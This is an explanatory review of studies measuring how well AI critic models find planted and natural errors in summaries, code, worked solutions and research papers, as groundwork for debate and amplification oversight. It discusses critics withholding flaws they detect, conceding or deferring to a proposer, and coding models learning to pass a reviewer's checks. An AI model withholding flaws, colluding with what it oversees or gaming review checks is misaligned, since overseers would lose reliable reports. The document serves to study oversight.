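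They also offered a less worrying explanation. A discriminator could learn to recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries tend to be poor, and mark a summary down without detecting a specific flaw in it. The critique would then not be leaving anything out, because a writing style is not an error that a judge could check.

Work on code has not settled the matter. McAleese and colleagues found that critics often caught planted bugs that a trained classifier had missed, and concluded that such a classifier was a poor measure of what a model knows.

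Larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own poor summaries more often than smaller models did, even though the flaws in the larger models' summaries were harder to find. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this trend to continue, and said it might disappear if the writer and the critic were both trained with reinforcement learning.

### Bugs planted in code

McAleese and colleagues trained a model in the GPT-4 family to be a critic, which they called CriticGPT. Each contractor planted a bug in a program, then ranked three model-written critiques of the altered program and a fourth made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. When they trained only on unaltered code, the critic did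 far worse. They suspected that this was because raters disagreed too much about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to.

CriticGPT was rewarded for satisfying a rater whose instructions favoured accurate, complete and concise critiques without nitpicks, which are complaints too small to matter. It was not rewarded for defeating the program's author, as a debater would be for defeating an opponent.

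Contractors checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this strictly, but the check made the bugs noticeably subtler, and they twice replaced the critic with a newer one. The check filtered out bugs that were easy for models but not those that were easy for people, so it probably put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison that followed.

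The main measure was critique-bug inclusion. A rater read the description of the planted bug and scored whether the critique pointed out that bug, from 1 ("definitely missed") to 7 ("definitely included"). If a program had several planted bugs, the rater scored each separately. The measure is close to recall, so false claims in a critique don't affect the score.

Both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model with a suitable prompt caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. Raters, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments than the models, and secondarily because they didn't know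 particular libraries or because the bugs were hard. By a rough extrapolation, a model not trained to write critiques would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT.

The lead was smaller on natural bugs, which a person had found earlier in code written by ChatGPT.

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
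| Person helped by CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The often-quoted 63% refers to two different preference rates. The paper's abstract uses it for the preference over human critiques, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* uses it for the preference over ChatGPT's. Neither is a detection rate, since raters also weighed style and brevity, and a rater with no preference would still choose the model's critique 50% of the time. People find these bugs easier to spot than planted ones, which may help explain why the models' lead was smaller.

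McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic claimed a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% similarly poorly. The critic clearly found some naturally occurring flaws that people had missed. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, and those reviewers had just read an argument against the answer, so the fourfold difference does not measure how much a critique improves a reviewer's ability to find flaws.

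### Invented bugs, and a search that controls them

In one published example, ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked only that the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir_old". CriticGPT caught this security hole, but it also complained that the program opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else. In another example, at least one of its complaints about an encryption program was false.

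Human reviewers wrote far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than either CriticGPT or ChatGPT. CriticGPT wrote fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered its rate quite high. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and less often added their own. Their finished critiques were more complete than those of people working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They also contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's, so the reviewers dismissed some of its false objections, but not all.

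A search procedure let McAleese and colleagues choose how much a critique should cover. It works in four rounds:

1. The procedure makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the program, then samples four ways of continuing with a comment.
2. The reward model scores the four drafts, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The critic has to quote another passage in each surviving draft, and the procedure again samples four continuations of each and keeps the best two overall.
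4. After two more rounds like the third, the procedure has 28 drafts, and it picks the one with the highest value of reward score + λ × number of quoted passages.

The last of these selects from every draft sampled along the way, 4 in the first round and 8 in each of the other three. The constant λ is a bonus for length. A higher value yields a longer critique that covers more real problems but also makes more false claims. Across the four values tried, CriticGPT's critiques quoted two to five passages on average. Most of the reported results use a setting that gives about four.

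Without the search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT on natural bugs, but its critiques could be less complete. The search restored completeness without retraining the critic. Raising λ increases both d and f from the earlier calculation, so the best setting depends on how well the judge dismisses false objections. McAleese and colleagues did not know the best setting for collecting training data, because finding it would have meant repeating the whole data collection and training a new model for each value of λ.

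### Five datasets checked by experts

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets of correct and flawed reasoning on harder subjects, with experts confirming what is wrong. Some of the flaws are seeded and others natural:

- Mathematics and science (Modified TheoremQA): a GPT-4 model inserted errors into expert solutions, and the researchers checked and corrected the results. This gave 95 flawed and 95 sound solutions.
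- Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond Plus): a GPT-4 model drafted deceptive solutions to 198 questions, and experts, most with doctorates, rewrote 165 of them to make the errors more likely to fool a non-expert. The researchers used 191.
- Medicine (Adversarial MedQA): the flaws are natural errors in a GPT-4 model's answers to exam questions, which the researchers chose mostly because the model got them wrong. Of the 222 answers they considered reliable, 160 are flawed.
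- Law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban (CELS): GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for opposite answers to each question, and at least two experts checked every sentence. The models had to defend an assigned answer, but nobody told them which errors to make.
- Coding (Python650): GPT-4 put bugs into half of 648 programs. The researchers kept only bugs that made the program fail a test and that GPT-4 did not then notice.

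The critic has to say whether a solution is correct or flawed and explain any errors. On the two science and mathematics sets, it gets credit only for the first error. A Claude Sonnet model compares its explanation with the expert's. The paper calls this grader Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gives the version code of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are also among the critics, so the grading may be biased towards Claude models.

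Recchia and colleagues had no detailed descriptions of the planted programming bugs, so they scored only the verdict on whether each program was flawed. OpenAI's o3-mini called 98% of the buggy programs flawed and wrongly rejected 3.5% of the sound ones, which is about as good as a human programmer's performance.

A harder test used written arguments about the programs. One program should print the three greatest heights in a list of ten mountains, but it skips repeated heights. The critic had to say what was wrong with an argument that the skipping did no harm. Another set contains arguments with the right verdict on a program but partly wrong reasons.

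A second version of the study, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), adds o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, all released in April or May 2025. The table gives the share of flawed items in which each critic named the same error as the experts. The best-critic column covers all eight models.

| Dataset | Source of flaws | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Best critic, 2026 | Human experts |
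|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | Seeded | 48% | 52% | 58% | 64% | 75% | 87% | – |
| Graduate-level science | Seeded | 31% | 41% | 53% | 65% | 62% | 69% | – |
| Medicine | Natural | 5% | 30% | 36% | 54% | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Law, by sentence | Natural, side assigned | 35% | 54% | 80% | 82% | 46% | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban, by sentence | Natural, side assigned | 35% | 53% | 55% | 62% | 72% | 87% | 87% |
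| Surgery, by sentence | Natural, side assigned | 45% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 85% |
| Arguments with a wrong verdict on code | Mixed | 33% | 45% | 54% | 61% | 60% | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with a right verdict on code | Mostly natural | 7% | 9% | 17% | 19% | 24% | 40% | 26% |

People and models both score lowest in the bottom row. Errors are evidently harder to find when nothing in the conclusion suggests a mistake. Such errors may also be harder to agree on, since the human figure is only 26% and an argument can have several weaknesses, only one of which the expert recorded.

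Such disagreement also limits scores on the seeded sets. Recchia and colleagues showed o3 the sound and flawed solutions side by side and asked where the flawed one first went wrong. Its answer matched the experts' 78.5% of the time in graduate-level science and 90.5% in mathematics. The best critics, which saw only the flawed solution, reached 69% and 87%. Many of their apparent misses may therefore be differences over which misleading step counts as the first error.

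The human column also needs careful reading. In medicine, clinicians often disagreed about the right answer, and a panel might have done much better than the 34% recorded for a single clinician.

### Correct verdicts and false alarms

The graduate-level science set contains a sound solution for every flawed one, so it shows both how often critics reach the right verdict without naming the error and how often they raise false alarms.

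| Critic | Calls flawed solutions flawed | Names the first error | Calls sound solutions flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini have almost perfect scores in the first column, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rejected 62% of the sound solutions, so its verdict of "flawed" was weak evidence against any particular one. With the invented judge from the earlier calculation (j = 0.8 and k = 0.4), it would give an honest proposer an advantage of about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o, which named fewer errors but raised fewer false alarms, would give about 19. If the judge believed false objections more readily, at k = 0.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be the worse critic for debate despite its higher detection rate, giving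 an advantage of 5 points compared with 12 for GPT-4o. A few of the false alarms may have identified real errors, because experts had to correct 45 of the 191 "sound" solutions during preparation and could have missed something.

The same models behaved quite differently on the medical answers. With essentially the same prompt, Llama 3.3 accepted all 62 sound answers, but also 76% of the flawed ones. Neither set of figures shows a fixed tendency to object or agree. One possible reason is that experts wrote the flawed science solutions to contain a definite wrong step, while the medical flaws were natural mistakes by another language model, on questions chosen because they are hard for language models. A critic that would make the same mistake about a disease has no basis for objecting to it.

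These figures give some support to the gap Saunders and colleagues proposed between detecting an error and stating it, but do not prove it. On the science set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 43-point gap between verdict and explanation could come entirely from its tendency to reject.

### Critics that review code at work

OpenAI now uses a critic to review code before programmers adopt it, because coding models produce more code than people can check thoroughly, and that code may contain severe bugs, "whether accidentally or intentionally" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). The critic comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code.

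According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, OpenAI's code reviewer can search the whole code base and run code. OpenAI favoured precision over recall when training it, to keep developers' trust. It was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and programmers inside OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz (2025) reported in a talk that it reviewed every internal pull request, that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive, and that it did much better with access to the whole code base than when it saw only the proposed change.

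None of these figures is a detection rate, because a programmer may act on a trivial comment or ignore a correct one, and nobody reacts to a bug that the reviewer missed. The reviewer is also part of the same Codex model that writes code, so the two could share blind spots. Trębacz raises two other risks: developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much, and models may learn to write code that passes its checks.

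Favouring precision makes sense for a tool that users can switch off. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, sorts their comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise, then divides the number of hits and suggestions by the number of noise comments. A reviewer that makes 10 bug hits, 30 valid suggestions and 60 noise comments has a precision of 10% as a bug finder, but a ratio of 0.67. According to *CR-Bench*, developers may tire of a tool with a low ratio and abandon it.

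More recent products differ widely in how they balance the same trade-off. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own review tool with two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on the AACR-Bench benchmark.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 16% |
| Codex | 5% | 28% |
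| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 12–20% | 25–38% |

At a precision of 7 or 8%, a developer reads about 13 comments for each one that matches a known issue. With Codex, the developer reads fewer than four, but Codex finds only one known issue in twenty. Within Claude Code, the newer Opus model found fewer issues than the older one, but a larger share of its comments were right. A newer model therefore doesn't always have a higher detection rate, since it may also comment less readily. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the tools, and it counts a true comment as wrong if the issue is missing from the benchmark's list.

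A reviewer tuned to what developers will tolerate could be a poor choice for debate or amplification, where a missed flaw may end up in the next model's training data. A judge that can easily dismiss false objections would do better with a critic that raises more objections than developers would tolerate.

### Which of these rates can be compared?

The 45% for summaries in 2022 was measured for people who had read eight critiques, while the 87% for mathematics in 2026 was measured for a model working alone. Other conditions also differ, so the results should not be read as a steady rise.

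| | Saunders and colleagues | McAleese and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Summaries of passages | Short programs | Worked solutions and arguments |
| Who looks for the flaw | A reader, with or without critiques | A critic, a person or both | A critic |
| Can the critic find nothing wrong? | No | Not when using the search | Yes |
| Who decides whether it found the flaw | The person who planted it | Programmers given its description | A language model |
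| Selection for difficulty | The writer tried to hide the flaw | A critic had to miss it at least once | Varies by dataset |

Comparisons within a study are sounder because only the critic changes. On the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, the best rate rose between the 2025 and 2026 versions from 66% to 80% in medicine, from 75% to 87% in mathematics, and from 72% to 87% in Lojban. It rose only from 65% to 69% in graduate-level science, where the experts' own labels leave little room for improvement, and did not change in law or surgery. The gains come from newer models, none released after May 2025, tested under nearly identical conditions.

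These datasets don't show whether seeded flaws are easier to find than natural ones. The best critics found 69% and 87% of the errors in the two seeded sets and 80% of the natural errors in medicine, but the sets also differ in subject, selection and scoring. The sentence-by-sentence rates aren't directly comparable either, because the critic judges every sentence instead of having to pick out the faulty one in a long argument.

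The most useful comparison for debate would measure d, f, j and k on the same items. Recchia and colleagues measured d and f but had no judge. Saunders and colleagues measured only the combined effect of critic and reader, and only on flawed summaries. McAleese and colleagues included judges in the experiment on competition problems described earlier, but critiques made no significant difference there.

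## How often do recent models find errors inserted into research papers?

The critics in the previous section mostly checked short texts. A research paper can run to twenty pages and make hundreds of claims, so checking one is closer to the work that debate and amplification are meant for. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 together use about 2,600 errors planted in papers and preprints. In all four, the critic works alone, with no opponent to rebut its objections, no judge to act on them, and no reward for winning. The studies therefore estimate d, the probability of finding a flaw, for a critic without the incentive that debate would add. They can't show how often a judge would believe the critic.

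### Four ways to break a paper

Xi and colleagues had a model list the main falsifiable claims of each of 623 machine-learning papers, then rewrite one or more passages to undermine each claim. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025. After the filters described earlier, and after keeping at most one error per paper from each model, 713 were left. Five critics read the altered papers as PDFs and quoted up to ten passages with suspected errors, listing the most serious first. A limit on the length of each passage stopped them from quoting the whole paper.

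To plant contradictions in papers, Teo and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 rewrite passages chosen at random, but some rewrites overturned a claim in the abstract while others changed a trivial detail. They therefore used the map of claims and evidence described earlier to choose one place at each distance from the main claims. This gave 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences, each inserted into a separate copy of its paper.

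Dycke and Gurevych (2026) made three altered versions of each paper, all of which break the link between evidence and conclusion. One changes a result so that it contradicts the conclusion drawn from it, another exaggerates a finding beyond what the evidence supports, and the third changes the conclusion. According to Xi and colleagues, the original study measured how far reviews shifted their attention to the paper's soundness, which does not show whether a review named the error. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) measured that directly in *ProReviewer*, using 115 of the papers. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the weaknesses listed in each review with a description of the error, and a detection counted only if the model was highly confident. People checked a sample of 50 of its decisions and found that 88% of the detections it credited were right.

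Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors are of four types, each at three levels of severity:

- Citations: a paper cited for an upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons is now cited for a lower limit.
- Numbers: an abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies, but the paper analyses 14.
- Mathematics: a sum becomes a product.
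- General issues: a sentence appeals to "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere else in the paper.

Each preprint has one clean copy and three altered copies, and each altered copy contains one error of each type. Critics found a subtle error about as often beside a blatant one as beside milder ones, so the errors in a copy don't seem to distract critics from one another. However, no copy had just one error, so the effect of having several at once is unknown.

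| Study | Planted errors | Critic | What it was told | Guesses that counted | Clean copies tested for false alarms? | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 | Five models | Quote passages with errors | Top passage | No | 5–9% |
| | | Same five | Same | Top ten passages | No | 20–39% |
| Fang and colleagues | 345 | Three prompted systems | Review the paper | All weaknesses in one review | No | 15–21% |
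| | | ProReviewer | Same | Same | No | 27% |
| Teo and colleagues | 1,164 | Their own system | Review the paper | One review | No | 28% |
| | | Same system | Same | Any of four reviews | No | 41% |
| | | Three earlier systems | Same | Any of four reviews | No | About 6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 | Three models | Write a referee report (one sentence) | Whole report | Yes | 11–64% |
| | | Same three | Check four kinds of error (471 words) | Whole report | Yes | 21–76% |
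| | | Same three | Detailed instructions (5,946 words) | Whole report | Yes | 37–81% |

In three of the four studies, the researchers tested a reviewing system they had built, and it performed best or close to best each time.

### Why the tests give such different rates

Claude Sonnet 4, writing one ordinary review, caught 28% of the contradictions planted by Teo and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only 22% of the errors planted by Xi and colleagues, although it was told to look for errors and could quote ten passages. The newer model is probably not a worse critic, because Xi and colleagues had filtered out the easier errors and their edits kept each paper consistent, whereas a planted contradiction usually leaves the original claim elsewhere in the paper.

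Repetition may also explain why contradictions of main claims are so much easier to catch. Papers usually state the main claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so changing it in one place creates a conflict with the others, whereas an experimental detail may appear only once. Teo and colleagues treat distance from the main claims as a measure of severity, but it may partly measure how often a paper repeats the altered point. Their system also read only the main text, up to ten pages, so it could not have found a contradiction in an appendix, where authors often put experimental details.

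Xi and colleagues also aimed their planted errors at central claims, and critics missed most of the errors. An important error can therefore be hard to find if the rest of the paper has been made consistent with it.

### Critics that list more find more

Xi and colleagues let critics quote up to ten passages, but most critics quoted fewer. The last column below gives the average number of passages a critic quoted per paper, divided by the share of errors it found.

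| Critic | Passages quoted per paper | Found in the first 3 | Found in the first 10 | Passages quoted per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 19% | 39% | 22 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 7.7 | 16% | 35% | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 16% | 23% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 13% | 22% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 16% | 20% | 19 |

The gap between the best and worst critics grows from less than 7 points with three passages each to 19 points with ten, mainly because GPT-5 and DeepSeek kept quoting passages after the others had stopped. All five critics quoted roughly 20 to 25 passages for every planted error they found. GPT-5's lead therefore comes largely from raising more objections, and a judge would have to read more than twice as many from it as from Gemini.

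Readiness to object is still a property of the model, and it is useful when missing a flaw has serious consequences. But a ranking based on ten guesses might not hold for a judge who has time for only three.

### One sentence or six thousand words

Zubeldia and colleagues varied the model and the prompt separately. The shortest prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report. A 471-word prompt asked the critic to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency, with a short example of each. The longest prompt was 5,946 words of detailed instructions from the researchers' own reviewing system, Skepthical. They gave all three prompts to three models and to Claude Code, which ran on one of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, but could also run programs and download papers.

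In this table, "false flags" are the share of a critic's objections to clean copies that were judged clearly false.

| Critic | Field | Found: one sentence | Found: 471 words | Found: 5,946 words | False flags: one sentence | False flags: 471 words | False flags: 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 60% | 69% | 61% | 8.7% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| | Machine learning | 64% | 76% | 81% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 13.0% |
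| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 37% | 53% | 53% | 1.0% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| | Machine learning | 44% | 66% | 72% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 12% | 21% | 37% | 7.0% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| | Machine learning | 11% | 49% | 51% | 3.5% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 29% | 53% | 61% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| | Machine learning | 34% | 67% | 73% | 7.4% | 12.0% | 6.8% |

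With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about 50 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini did. The longest prompt cut the gap to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning. So about half of the original gap came from what each model does by default when asked for a review, and better instructions could remove it. The rest may reflect a difference in ability, though a prompt written for Gemini might narrow it further.

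The 471-word prompt produced most of the improvement in most cases. It listed the four kinds of error the researchers had planted. Someone checking an unfamiliar paper could not know in advance which kinds it contained. The categories are broad, but the gain would probably be smaller for errors outside them, such as a missing control experiment.

In astrophysics, the shorter instructions also raised the share of false flags to between 17% and 27%, mostly because the models mistakenly objected to the mathematics. The longest prompt brought the share back down to between 3% and 6% and kept most or all of the gain in detection, except for GPT-5.5, whose detection rate fell almost to its starting level. In machine learning, the longest prompt did not reduce false flags in the same way, and the three models' rates stayed between 11% and 23%.

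### Tools help when the critic uses them

With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code did worse than a single call to the model it runs on, by 8 points in astrophysics and 9 in machine learning. In the astrophysics runs, it read the paper and replied without running any code, which may explain the result. With the longest prompt, it worked through a median of nine steps per paper and wrote 21 multi-line programs, and its detection rate rose by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. Each review also took about six times as long and cost five times as much.

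Most of that gain came from the instructions. A single call to Claude with the same long prompt found 53% of the astrophysics errors, and adding tools raised this to 61%. The extra detections were in numbers and mathematics, which a program can check. In machine learning, where the preprints had fewer equations, tools made no significant difference.

Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 29%. Its procedure requires it to pick out up to ten important statements that rely on a citation, download the cited papers, and have a model compare the statements with them. Claude Code could also download cited papers but never did. Most of the errors that Skepthical's citation check missed were in statements it had not selected.

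In machine learning, this advantage disappeared. Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors, while GPT-5.5 and Claude found 58% with the long prompt and no access to the cited papers. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this to the models' familiarity with the field. A reader who knew the subject could have rejected 14 of the 45 machine-learning citation errors without opening the cited paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. That difference explains only about a quarter of the models' improvement over astrophysics. The rest came from finding more of every kind of citation error, including those that seemed to require the cited paper.

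Overall, Skepthical found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 77% in machine learning papers. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found nearly as many, 69% and 76%, but a much larger share of its flags were false. Skepthical's added complexity therefore seems to have improved precision more than detection.

### Changing the procedure

Teo and colleagues also tried to separate the model's effect from that of the system around it. Their reviewer reads a paper three times, to outline it, to take detailed critical notes, and to write the review. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4, while the three earlier systems they compared it with ran on OpenAI models. When they moved one of the three to the same Claude model, it found many more contradictions than before, especially in main claims, but still far fewer than their own system. The rebuilt system also read each paper in full, whereas the original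 truncated long papers, so some of the gain may have come from reading more of the paper rather than from the change of model.

Fang and colleagues provide a cleaner test. ProReviewer, a small model with 8 billion parameters, reads a paper section by section and logs claims, questions and notes. It marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be checked, and revises the log as it reads. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite a log entry. ProReviewer found 27% of the planted errors. Another reviewer, built on the same model and trained in the same stages with the same rewards, did not work this way and found 17%. Neither was rewarded for finding planted errors.

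ProReviewer's lead over the best prompted system is less certain. That system used a 397-billion-parameter model and found 21% of the inserted errors. If we treat the 345 altered papers as independent, the 6-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 12 points.

ProReviewer noted some of the errors it missed in its log while reading, but left them out of the review's list of weaknesses. The log shows directly the gap between detecting and stating errors that Saunders and colleagues could only infer. ProReviewer may have left these errors out for a reason, such as judging them minor. A judge who received both the log and the review could recover them, but would have to read more and would also find mistakes in the log. Human reviewers checked 172 of the log entries cited in reviews and found that 13% misrepresented the paper, often because ProReviewer had read the wrong row or column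 of a table.

### Which errors critics miss

Critics missed citation errors most often. Averaged over the systems that detected a meaningful number of errors, Zubeldia and colleagues report these rates:

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Astrophysics: blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Machine learning: blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 72% | 57% | 71% |
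| Mathematics | 47% | 59% | 55% | 64% |
| General issues | 54% | 69% | 71% | 81% |

Models missed three quarters of even the blatant citation errors in astrophysics, including some that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. Finding such an error takes knowledge from outside the paper, while a critic can often find an arithmetic error from the text alone. This suggests that a critic in a debate should be able, and required, to look things up.

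The three prompted systems tested by Fang and colleagues also did poorly on exaggerated findings, catching only 9% or 10% of them, compared with 16% to 26% of altered results and 20% to 27% of altered conclusions. Nothing in the paper flatly contradicts an exaggerated finding, so the critic has to judge how much the evidence supports. ProReviewer caught 24% to 29% of each type. Its 24% on exaggerated findings may be a little too high, because the matching model sometimes counted a general request to discuss the limits of the results as catching the exaggeration. When ProReviewer failed, it had often overlooked an inconsistency between numbers or misjudged which of two things caused the other.

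Small models trained to imitate human reviewers did worst. Fang and colleagues tested two, which caught 2% and 5% of the planted errors. Two other small specialised reviewers found less than 3% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

### Do critics miss the same errors?

Adding a second critic helps little if it shares the first one's blind spots, which was a concern for amplification. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which astrophysics errors six reviewers or groups of reviewers caught. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means that two critics agree no more often than chance and 1 means that they catch exactly the same errors.

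The correlation between the misses of Skepthical and Claude Code with the long prompt was 0.27 overall but only about 0.04 on citations and on numbers, so their misses on those two types were almost independent. Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code found 91%, so together they should find about 98%. On citations they found 47% and 27%, and together should find about 60%. Both use Claude Opus 4.7, though Skepthical also uses models from OpenAI and Google. Critics that share a model can apparently still miss different errors if their procedures differ. The critics agreed somewhat more about which papers were hard, so several of them may still miss the errors in a difficult paper.

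### False alarms on clean papers

Zubeldia and colleagues report false-flag rates mostly below 10% for their main systems, but critics still objected to clean papers. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the 15 clean machine-learning preprints, almost nine per paper, and 12 of them were clearly false. An objection from such a critic is weak evidence that anyone has tampered with the paper, although many of its complaints may be fair.

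The false-flag rate can also rise while the critic improves. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 objections to the same preprints, and 9 were clearly false. Its false-flag rate rose from 9% to 13% because the long prompt reduced the number of general comments, which are seldom wrong. But it made fewer false objections in total, and the share of planted errors it found rose by 17 percentage points.

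Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. The mathematics figures may be too high, because the researchers judged those objections with Skepthical's own mathematics checker, which may have marked some correct ones as false. The checker had identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical's astrophysics reviews caught. Using it may also have favoured Skepthical over its competitors.

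## Do models object to a wrong answer when they are free to agree?

A critic in a debate faces a proposer that argues back, unlike the critics that reviewed research papers, and it can agree with the proposer unless it must object. A common worry is that language models agree by default, because developers train them partly on people's approval and people like to be agreed with. Debate would then lack the opposition that its theory assumes.

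Accepting a wrong answer is weak evidence that a critic is cooperative, though. A critic that looked hard for a flaw and missed it would also accept the answer, and its transcript could look the same.

### Missing, withholding and conceding

A critic can miss a flaw, detect it but not report it to the judge, or report it and then concede when the proposer replies. In an invented example, one critic detects 30% of flaws and always reports and defends them. A second detects 60% but reports only half of those, and a third reports the full 60% but concedes half. Each leaves the judge with standing objections to 30% of the flaws. A more capable model would help in the first case, but the other two critics already detect twice as many flaws as they leave objections to.

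| Failure | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Missing | The same model doesn't find the flaw in repeated fresh attempts either, with nobody defending the answer |
| Withholding | The critic's notes or reasoning name the flaw, but its critique leaves it out |
| Conceding | The critic names the flaw, then withdraws the objection although the proposer's reply does not answer it |

Each observation needs a control. Fresh attempts should include sound answers, to show whether the critic rejects almost everything. Notes may be incomplete, so a flaw missing from them may still have influenced the model. A critic ought to withdraw an objection that the proposer has refuted, so an experimenter could send it two kinds of reply, one with an argument and one that merely insists the answer is right. If the critic withdrew a true objection after the second kind, it would be hard to argue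 that it had been persuaded.

Models may have withheld flaws in earlier studies, as suggested by the gap between discrimination and critique on summaries and by the errors that ProReviewer logged but left out of its reviews. Neither study had a proposer that could argue back.

### What critics did when they could choose

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree or disagree with a proposer's answer. The critic reads the answer and works through it before declaring its position. The proposer and critic then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The same model plays proposer and critic, and the judge is from the same model family.

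The experiments used 976 programming-competition problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The flaws were natural mistakes rather than planted errors, made by models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems.

The table shows the critics' verdicts as shares of wrong and correct answers, calculated from the counts that Elasky and colleagues report.

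| Proposer and critic | Task | Wrong answers the critic accepted | Correct answers the critic rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 37% | 16% |

Critics that were free to agree still rejected between 47% and 78% of the wrong answers. But most of their mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers, even though they saw fewer wrong answers than correct ones. The puzzle figures are rough because each critic saw fewer than 50 wrong answers. All the figures count only verdicts on whether an answer was right, so the share of flaws that critics named could be lower.

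This imbalance is what cooperative critics would produce, but it is also what honest critics of limited ability would produce.

The critics' reasoning somewhat supports the second explanation. Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model read the transcripts and classify what each critic had done. In 85% to 100% of the over-endorsements, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within it. In one case from a mathematics pilot, the proposer interpreted a problem about 25 students and some candy in a way that made the answer 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and endorsed 300, which is not the official answer.

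In those cases, the critics seem to have missed the flaw rather than found it and withheld it. However, a single model made the classification, and nobody had checked its reliability against human readers. A critic that adopts the proposer's framing could also be deferring before it starts checking. Comparing critics that solve the problem before seeing the proposer's answer with critics that solve it afterward would help distinguish deference from simply missing the flaw.

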